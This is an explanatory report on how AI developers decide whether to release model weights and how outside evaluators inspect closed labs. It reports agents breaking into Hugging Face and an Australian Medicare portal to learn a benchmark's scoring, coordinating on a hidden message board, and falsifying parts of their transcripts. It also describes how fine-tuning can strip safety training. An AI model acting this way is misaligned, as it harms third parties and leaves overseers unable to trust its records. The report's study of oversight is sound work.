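The savings range from 60% to 98% based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may vary. Both attackers and companies checking their own software could afford many more searches for flaws at these prices, so the low cost is a benefit as well as part of the risk.

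People who download a model also avoid the cost of training one. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. This is a large saving for a university department that wants to adapt a model to a neglected language. But it is less clear how many users would otherwise have trained their own model. Most would probably have paid for an API or gone without.

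Open weights also benefit researchers. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on access to weights for some of its safety work. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that simulated human behaviour, including abusive speech that the safety filters on most closed models would have blocked. Closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes experiments that used them impossible to repeat, but a researcher with a copy of a model's weights can repeat an experiment years later.

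The evidence on transparency is more mixed. Kapoor and colleagues noted that developers of major open models tended to disclose more than closed developers in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the 2025 edition, the median open developer scored slightly lower than the median closed one.

The gains from innovation are also limited. Kapoor and colleagues note that open developers usually don't see how people use their models, so they cannot learn from users' conversations as closed developers do.

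Kapoor and colleagues accept that their six steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model, because the steps leave out the benefits of release and what society loses if the developer keeps the model closed. In cybersecurity, researchers could compare benefits and harms directly by counting the flaws that defenders find and fix with an open model before anyone exploits them, and the successful attacks that used the model. Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 flaws is a start for closed models, although it covers flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. A count for open models would be harder to make, because developers cannot see who is using the weights.

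## Case histories of release decisions

Case histories can sometimes show why a developer released a model or held it back, especially when a lawsuit has made private documents public. Experiments can estimate how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, but they can't show the developer's reasons. For each case, the relevant questions are what the developer withheld, from whom, for what stated reason, and what happened next. Stated reasons need the most care, because a company that keeps a model from criminals usually keeps it from competitors too, and so may also have a commercial motive.

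### OpenAI's founding promise

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, including code, and to share any patents with the world. The announcement did not commit OpenAI to publishing everything and did not mention model weights.

The founders were more guarded about openness in private. Musk left in 2018 and sued in February 2024, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that thousands of pages of evidence became public in January 2026. A forum user has gathered many of the founders' emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In June 2015, Altman was already proposing an ongoing discussion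 about which work to open-source. In November, three weeks before OpenAI was announced, he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

In January 2016, a correspondent sent Musk a blog post arguing that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that the post concerned a scenario in which AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. In that case, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building advanced AI, but that until then sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup" five minutes later.

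TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes that openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. Other emails partly support this. Musk told the new team that recruitment was its top priority, and OpenAI could not match its rivals' pay. It first offered founding members $175,000 a year, then added $100,000 the day after the launch. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's AI laboratory. Freedom to publish may have partly made up for the lower pay. But months earlier, Altman had told Musk that spreading AI among many individuals seemed the safest future, so recruitment was not the founders' only reason for openness.

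In his email, written when OpenAI had no product to protect, Sutskever gave a practical reason for sharing, recruitment, and a safety reason for stopping. This is close to the reverse of what people often assume, that OpenAI opened out of idealism and closed for money. OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in its public reply to Musk's lawsuit, but the quotation in the main text ended just before the words about recruitment.

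According to the same reply, OpenAI's leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, and later that year they and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. The Charter does not give competition as a reason to publish less.

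The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a jury deliberated for less than two hours in May 2026 before finding that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The lawsuit therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

### GPT-2, released in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published the smallest of four versions and withheld the others from the public, saying people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, describe the next nine months in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

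| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI and its partners knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Misuse seemed possible, but OpenAI was unsure how to describe the risk |
| May | 355 million | Talk of misuse on public forums had declined; a simple detector was 88% accurate on text from the smallest version but 74% on the largest |
| August | 774 million | Readers found selected fake news from this version about as credible as real articles |
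| November | 1.5 billion | The largest version was only a little more convincing than the one before; a better detector was about 95% accurate |

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested how credible readers found GPT-2's articles. They gave three versions of the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had each version continue it 20 times, and picked the three or four most readable results. Readers rated the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for the two larger versions, which was statistically similar to the real article. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the two largest versions differed less from each other than the 355-million and 774-million versions did. By November, OpenAI therefore had evidence that releasing the last version would add little persuasive power to what people could already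 download. Staged release is most useful when it produces this kind of evidence, because the developer can still act on it.

OpenAI's detector was about 95% accurate when tested on equal numbers of human and machine texts, but a larger share of the texts it flags would be human where machine text is rare. If 100 of 10,000 articles on a website came from GPT-2, and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would correctly flag 95 articles and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six flagged articles would be human. Attackers can also make detection harder by training the model further. When researchers did this to GPT-2 with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell to 76%. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected platforms to keep relying on other signs of abuse, such as many accounts sharing one internet address.

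OpenAI watched online forums for misuse and found some discussion but no sign that anyone was carrying it out. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI attributed much of their interest to press coverage of its own announcement. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring could easily miss governments and skilled criminals.

Four research organisations studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before they were available to the public. One of them, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing and found that it quickly learned each ideology. OpenAI gave partners either the model itself, under a non-commercial contract, or secure access to its output. OpenAI also published a generic version of the contract, so outsiders could at least see the terms.

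Withholding GPT-2 became less effective once others reproduced it. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, and a group of students at Brown University did so independently. Leahy decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers, while the Brown group released a similar model, partly to prove that it could. OpenAI concluded that withholding the model no longer offered much protection, because it had already described the method.

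### GPT-4 and its two reasons

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, anyone could pay to use it, but the technical report left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the computing power, the training method and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would matter more later. He also called the company's earlier openness a mistake.

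The 2018 Charter correctly predicted that OpenAI would publish less, but left out what became the main reason. The people involved had also acquired a financial stake. Heath reports that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. Outsiders could no longer assume that his safety argument was disinterested, though the shares don't make it wrong, and he had made it in 2016, when OpenAI had no shares to own.

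One way to distinguish safety from commercial motives for secrecy is to ask how long each would last. If OpenAI hid GPT-4's details because models that capable were dangerous, that reason weakened once anyone could download a stronger model. A commercial reason lasts as long as the old details hint at how the company builds its new models. Another way is to ask whether the lab would share the details confidentially with a safety regulator. A regulator poses little risk of misuse, so concern about misuse alone would not explain a refusal.

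### Meta's changes of policy

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Meta said it wanted to prevent misuse, so it barred commercial use and approved researchers' applications for the weights case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. In 2022, Stability AI had planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before releasing the weights, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

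These leaks show that an approval process can do little once files are on other people's computers, because a single recipient can share them with everyone. The leaks don't show how much harm followed, since most people who downloaded LLaMA left no record of what they did with it.

Meta responded in July 2023 with a more open release, Llama 2, which allowed commercial as well as research use, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. That threshold affected only a handful of Meta's largest competitors, so it is hard to see as a safety measure.

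Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in an open letter in July 2024. He wrote that giving Llama away would not cost Meta revenue, because the company did not make its money by selling access to models, and that he wanted to avoid depending on a rival's closed system. He also argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

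In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. It published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August, and Muse Spark Open followed, but Meta still keeps its best models closed. Alexandr Wang gave security and performance reasons. Zuckerberg's letter also suggests a commercial one, since Meta has less reason to give models away if it wants to sell access to them. Muse Spark Open's licence fits this explanation, because its revenue limit protects Meta's sales but doesn't make dangerous uses any harder.

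Meta's policy changed several times in less than four years, even though the same person controlled the company throughout. This supports Bostrom's warning that rivals cannot count on a lab's openness if the lab can end it at will. Users who had built on Llama had no right to its successor.

### DeepSeek and OpenAI's return to open weights

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, which paid for its early research. It publishes its models' weights and describes its methods in papers, but withholds the training data and most of the training code. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained the policy to the Chinese business publication 36Kr in July 2024. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing quickly, and that a company's lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning. He added that a company loses little by publishing and earns the respect that attracts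 talented people.

This is close to Sutskever's argument about recruitment, except that Liang expected it to keep applying. Other motives probably contributed. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so publishing weights lets DeepSeek reach customers it lacks the computers to serve. Giving away weights also advertises its low-priced API. An interview with a founder is better evidence of how he wants people to see the company than of how he weighs these considerations in private.

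DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, putting pressure on American labs. Later that month, Altman wrote in a public question-and-answer session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed. In July he postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests, saying that the company could not take weights back once they were out. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

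DeepSeek's success probably made OpenAI want to publish a model, because developers who built on free Chinese models had less need of OpenAI's. OpenAI's worst-case tests helped determine whether it could publish this one, and gave it a safety argument for going ahead. The company kept its most capable models closed, so the release put little of its revenue at risk.

### MIRI's undisclosed research

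The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, studied how to keep very advanced AI under control. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI had no product to sell, which makes its secrecy easier to interpret than OpenAI's. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to the problem of dangerous research.

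Soares worried mainly that nobody could tell in advance which insights would help people build more powerful AI. He thought a safety insight would be harmless to share if it resembled interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors in a calculation and never makes the calculation faster. Probability theory doesn't by itself let a computer recognise a cat, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. If MIRI's ideas turned out to resemble probability theory, publishing them might speed up the technology MIRI feared.

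Soares also thought that secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. Some had avoided whole lines of thought because they would have to work out the dangers before sharing anything, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where they had agreed to keep everything private. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that they got much from half-finished ideas. He compared such ideas to Michael Faraday's long laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into equations.

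MIRI expected the policy to make recruiting and fundraising harder, bring in less useful criticism, and limit how much it could help researchers elsewhere. Soares called these drawbacks substantial but expected the policy to speed up MIRI's own research on the whole.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he reported that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he did not assess the secrecy policy. Some staff left. MIRI later made policy work and public communication its priorities.

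Most ambitious theoretical projects fail, including published ones, so secrecy did not necessarily cause this failure, although outside critics might have found a flaw sooner. Other people can learn from a published failure, but nobody outside MIRI could examine the abandoned work, so another group could work for years on the same idea. The predicted loss of funding did not clearly occur. MIRI reported about $6.4 million in support for 2020, enough that it skipped its usual formal fundraiser, though most of the money came from a single foundation that already knew it well.

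### Structured access

GPT-2's partners and LLaMA's approved researchers could receive the weights. A developer can avoid the risk of a leak by outside users if it keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an interface. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described this as an emerging approach to releasing AI safely. The developer has to limit what people can do with the model and stop them from escaping those limits by altering or copying it. Shevlane therefore preferred cloud services to software that runs on the user's own computer.

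A request first reaches the developer's computers, where software can check which account sent it and whether it breaks the rules. The model then produces an answer, which another program may block before the user sees it. Because these checks are separate from the weights, different customers can use the same model under different limits.

Structured access also serves a company's commercial interests. When OpenAI launched its API in 2020, it gave several reasons for not publishing the weights, and it listed revenue to pay for research before the ability to respond to misuse. Because structured access serves both purposes equally well, a company's decision to adopt it is weak evidence of which one mattered more.

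In 2026, developers began to sort users much more finely, mainly because of their models' hacking ability.

| Model | Who gets the restricted capability | What other people can use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Organisations that Anthropic selected | Anthropic's less capable models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Customers whom Anthropic approves | Fable 5.1, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards |
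| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A small group of testers | A version that refuses advanced hacking requests |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, but with Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 it restricts only some uses of a model it sells widely. OpenAI does the same with Astra. This approach gives ordinary customers most of the benefit but relies more on safeguards, because somebody who steals an approved customer's password or gets around the filters could use the model's dangerous ability. Mythos Preview had no public version for outsiders to attack.

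In a new statement of principles, quoted in ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, OpenAI foresees periods when it must "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". The quoted passage leaves open who decides when such a period has begun.

### Who chooses the recipients

In each of these arrangements, the developer chose who got access. Developers usually make the general categories public. Meta, for instance, said it would consider academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society for LLaMA. But belonging to an eligible category doesn't guarantee access. A small company that writes software for hospitals may count as a defender and still not get the strongest tools. If the developer gives no reasons, the company can't tell whether it failed a security check or was overlooked because it was small.

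When a developer chooses who gets early access to a model, researchers who depend on that access may hesitate to publish unflattering results, which can distort what the public learns. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users, partly so that they can report faults without fear of losing access. The board might also choose people the developer would overlook, which would reveal a wider range of uses before the full release. It would need the developer's cooperation and enough security expertise to avoid approving an attacker.

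OpenAI has something closer to an internal check. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the safety committee of the company's nonprofit board is supposed to be able to halt a release and may not consider shareholders' profits when deciding. This power resembles the veto that Altman promised Musk in November 2015. But it only covers whether OpenAI releases a model, and a rejected applicant has nowhere to appeal. Outsiders cannot tell how often the committee has objected unless OpenAI publishes the committee's decisions.

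Selective access can still do a lot of good while it lasts, as it did when defenders used Mythos Preview to find flaws. But open models are only months behind, so a developer has little time to correct a poor choice of recipients, and a defender who gets access late may gain nothing from it.

### The decisions nobody took

No one can know what would have happened if OpenAI had published all of GPT-2 in February 2019. The lack of visible misuse might mean that the fears were exaggerated, or that nine months of warnings and research on detection helped. The Brown students' release is a partial comparison, because they made a similar model public while OpenAI was still holding back its own. OpenAI reported no significant misuse after that either, which is some evidence that the full model posed little immediate danger. But skilled misusers would have tried to stay hidden, and the result can't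 be applied to models that can break into computer networks.

Famous cases are a poor sample of release decisions. Suppose that developers make 100 restricted releases, of which two leak, and that journalists report every leak but only one in 20 of the uneventful releases. Readers will hear of about seven releases, including both leaks, and may think the risk of a leak is nearly 30% when it is 2%. The bias can also run the other way, because nobody can study a dangerous model that a lab shelved without telling anyone, or a theft of model weights that the thief kept secret.

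The documents are selective too. OpenAI's emails became public through a lawsuit between two founders, and each side had reasons to emphasise different passages. No comparable lawsuit has exposed how Meta or DeepSeek made its decisions, so their motives may look simpler only because outsiders have mostly seen their public explanations.

Cases are more informative when the people involved wrote down their expectations beforehand. MIRI did this with its list of drawbacks, so outsiders can check at least its prediction about fundraising. Before each decision to release or withhold a model, a developer could likewise record what harm it expects, how soon it expects competitors to catch up, and what evidence would change its mind. If it filed these records with an outside body, including those for models it withheld, researchers could later compare all of its decisions instead of only the famous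 ones.

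## Outside inspection of closed labs

Unless the law requires access, outsiders can check a developer's records or unreleased models only with the developer's permission. A lab can let evaluators examine a model without giving them a copy, so the model can stay closed. The amount of scrutiny depends on what evaluators may see and what they may publish. In 2026, AI agents from two leading labs broke into other organisations' computers, and the investigations into these break-ins show in unusual detail how outside inspections work.

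### What evaluators can check at each level of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access adds the rest of the internals, including the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how small changes to those numbers would change the output. It also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further). "Outside-the-box" access provides information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model, and help from the developer's staff.

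| Access | What the evaluator gets | Example of a claim that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model's answers to the evaluator's own questions | "The model refuses 95% of requests for help with hacking" |
| The model's internals | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | "Safety training removed a dangerous ability and did not merely hide it" |
| Documents and staff | Code, training data, internal test results and interviews | "Before release, we fixed every serious fault our own tests had found" |

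An evaluator who can query a model can measure its refusal rate, while someone who has only read the model card must trust the reported figure. Queries are much less useful for checking claims about hidden abilities, because a model may refuse a request that it could carry out. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, so an evaluator who can fine-tune the model can test whether it then carries out requests it had refused. Claims about fixing faults depend on what the company knew and did, which evaluators can't learn from the weights.

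Access to a developer's documents and staff differs in kind, not degree, from access to its models, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its internals but may have none of the developer's records.

Queries can reveal a model's faults but cannot prove that it has none. If an evaluator sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests and the model handles all of them safely, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model fails less than about 0.1% of the time. A service that answers ten million such requests a day could still fail on 10,000 of them. Attackers don't choose their requests at random. With access to the model's gradients, a program can search for inputs that make the model fail, including apparent gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to think of.

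Casper and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If the evaluator can only query the model, they have to look for signs of pandering in its answers. Access to the internals also lets them test whether the model's activations reveal if a user is conservative or liberal. If the activations don't, this is stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two groups differently. The methods are still imperfect, so failing to find something in the activations does not guarantee that it is absent.

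*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is insufficient, since access can be necessary without being sufficient. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders assess their models before release, so even this minimum is not universal.

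No level of access solves the problem of predicting how a model will behave in the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings tested.

Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions secret from the lab, because a developer that knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing a test setup in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It also reports that the secure computation for one confidential biosecurity test took just over a minute.

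### A checklist for independence

An evaluator with excellent access may still depend on the lab in other ways. A lab that pays for an inspection can hire a different evaluator next time. A lab can also avoid awkward questions if it chooses what the evaluator asks, and remove findings if the report needs its approval. A short deadline can leave similar gaps in the report, because the evaluator may not have time to find out what is missing.

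The checklist below applies these concerns to the best-documented inspection so far. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a hacking benchmark when hundreds of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. METR and Redwood Research investigated together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

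| Question | Most independent answer | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Somebody with no stake in the result | METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI |
| Who chooses the questions? | The evaluator | They agreed on seven with OpenAI; six were close to METR's earlier proposals, and OpenAI asked for the other |
| Who may publish without approval? | The evaluator, apart from narrow redactions that it can describe | METR could describe the scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |
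| How long does the evaluator have? | As long as the questions require | Six days on site over three visits, two of them added later at OpenAI's invitation |

The investigation does well on payment but less well on the other questions. OpenAI had a broad right to redact, but METR could state publicly whether there were any important redactions that the report did not mention, and it said there were none. Readers have to trust METR on this, as they do with its study of Anthropic.

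METR also disclosed two problems that the checklist misses. First, it wants companies to invite investigators again, and it acknowledged that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Second, the transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had lied.

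The same evaluator can inspect the same lab twice under very different terms. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Readers therefore need to check the terms of each report, even when they know the evaluator well.

### What the outsiders added

On the first visit, OpenAI showed the investigators about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and part of an unauthorised message board that the agents had used. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the whole board.

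The investigators then tested whether the collection was complete by taking a random sample of messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the collection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators could then link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the collection. With a sample of that size, the true share could still be as low as about 95%, but the collection was much more complete than the one OpenAI had first selected.

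The fuller evidence changed the findings. METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. In July, The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's account as saying that the agents broke in to steal solutions. On the third visit, the investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. This matters for future inspections because evaluators rely on such records to find out what agents did.

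The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether its planned remedies would work, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR's report therefore gives outsiders a good account of what the agents did in one week, but little basis for judging whether OpenAI can prevent it from happening again.

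The two reports of August 26 don't fully corroborate each other, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's investigation for its report, and METR did not see that report before publication.

### How long disclosure takes

The time a lab takes to disclose an incident is another possible measure of openness. It includes the time from the event to its discovery, which mostly reflects how well the lab monitors its systems, and the time from discovery to disclosure, which reflects how willing the lab is to tell people.

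The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. It had acknowledged this publicly by late July, roughly a week after the discovery. METR and Redwood arrived on July 29 and published their findings 37 days after the discovery and 46 days after the attack began.

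OpenAI took much longer to report another intrusion. On June 18, its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days later. If a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack uncovered the access, OpenAI learned of it no earlier than July 20 and took at most 52 days to report it. If OpenAI discovered it only in September, nearly all of the delay came from its monitoring failing to detect the access.

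ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes the hacking of an Australian government website in a series of admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic made one of these admissions. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, at least three months earlier.

The quick acknowledgement in July is weak evidence of openness, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A better test is an intrusion the victim has not noticed, because the victim then depends on the developer to report it. Delay also does the most harm in these cases, since the victim cannot close the security gap or check what the intruder took.

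A lab judged only on how quickly it discloses incidents could put off formally "discovering" them, or stop looking for them. Early explanations can also be wrong, as METR's repeated revisions show. A lab could avoid much of this by telling the victim at once, publishing a short notice soon after, and waiting to explain the incident until investigators have the evidence. It would also need to publish how many incidents it has found. ITPro reports that California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If that number is right, delays in the few famous cases are weak evidence of OpenAI's usual practice.

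### The promise of embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab for weeks or months, so they may notice problems that a test of a finished model would miss. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Reuters reports that he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

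Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, although METR's team was the first to receive employee-like access. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a lab should do this work. Faculty may still do a good job, but it fails the payment test more clearly than METR does.

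Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods and conclusions and decide what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. A new evaluator paid by Anthropic therefore has less freedom to publish than an established one, even though it has a greater need to demonstrate its independence.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows the four evaluators' tasks and a notable limit on each.

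| Evaluator | Task | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine safety controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees the team may question |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
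| Goodfire | Study models' internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits of their work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from them for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site engagement.

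These agreements give outsiders much more than query access, and a valuable right to explain what they could not check. But thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is one of the main things an embedded evaluator could do that an outside tester cannot. The evaluators also don't have access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, where they might see staff discussing a problem before anyone writes a report about it.

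Evaluators may not need employee-level access to answer every question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Evaluators can therefore examine unreleased models with less access than employees have, but they need broader access to examine the company.

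### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers have no agreement with a lab and test its models through an ordinary account. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tests those safeguards may lose the account or face legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections ("red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for such research.

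A malicious user could pretend to be a researcher, so the company needs a way to tell the two apart. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted independent bodies, such as universities, screen applicants. This would stop a company from favouring researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

A closed lab gives up little by offering a safe harbour, because it doesn't have to reveal anything new. The safe harbour also brings in people no lab would have thought to invite, some of whom know more about medicine or minority languages than a safety evaluator does. But these people still have only black-box access and can't see the companies' records of how people use the models. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships typically require company approval before publication. They also expect that companies will need some protection from liability before sharing usage records, because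 the records could expose them to lawsuits.

### Employees as a source

Employees often know about a problem before any evaluator does, and can tell an inspector which documents to ask for. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to end agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

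Weeks before the request about agreements, journalists had revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it would drop the practice, and that October it published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it graded to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. A published policy lets employees and outsiders see what the company has promised, but not how it treats people who raise concerns.

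A dispute in October 2026 shows why this is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to working with such evaluators. All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, thezvi reports.

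Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and with whom. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking even if OpenAI was right about the rules. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about phone searches. Inspectors who rely on interviews will learn less from frightened employees, particularly if the company also chooses whom they may interview. Clear written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both staff and the company's secrets.

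### Why labs limit access, and the replies

Labs give security as one reason for limiting access, since an evaluator could leak a model's weights or have them stolen. Even without a copy, someone who can run enough calculations on a model may be able to reconstruct some of its weights. Casper and colleagues reply that developers can reduce the risk with interfaces that run an evaluator's tests on the lab's own computers, though they accept that researchers have yet to work out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure. They say secure rooms on site can also reduce the risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities.

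Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators remember what they have seen. According to Reuters, the labs have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Having an employee watch may protect secrets but make interviews less frank. Casper and colleagues point out that a lab's own staff may be a greater risk, since competitors regularly recruit them. Financial auditors also handle valuable secrets, under contracts and professional rules that carry penalties for leaks.

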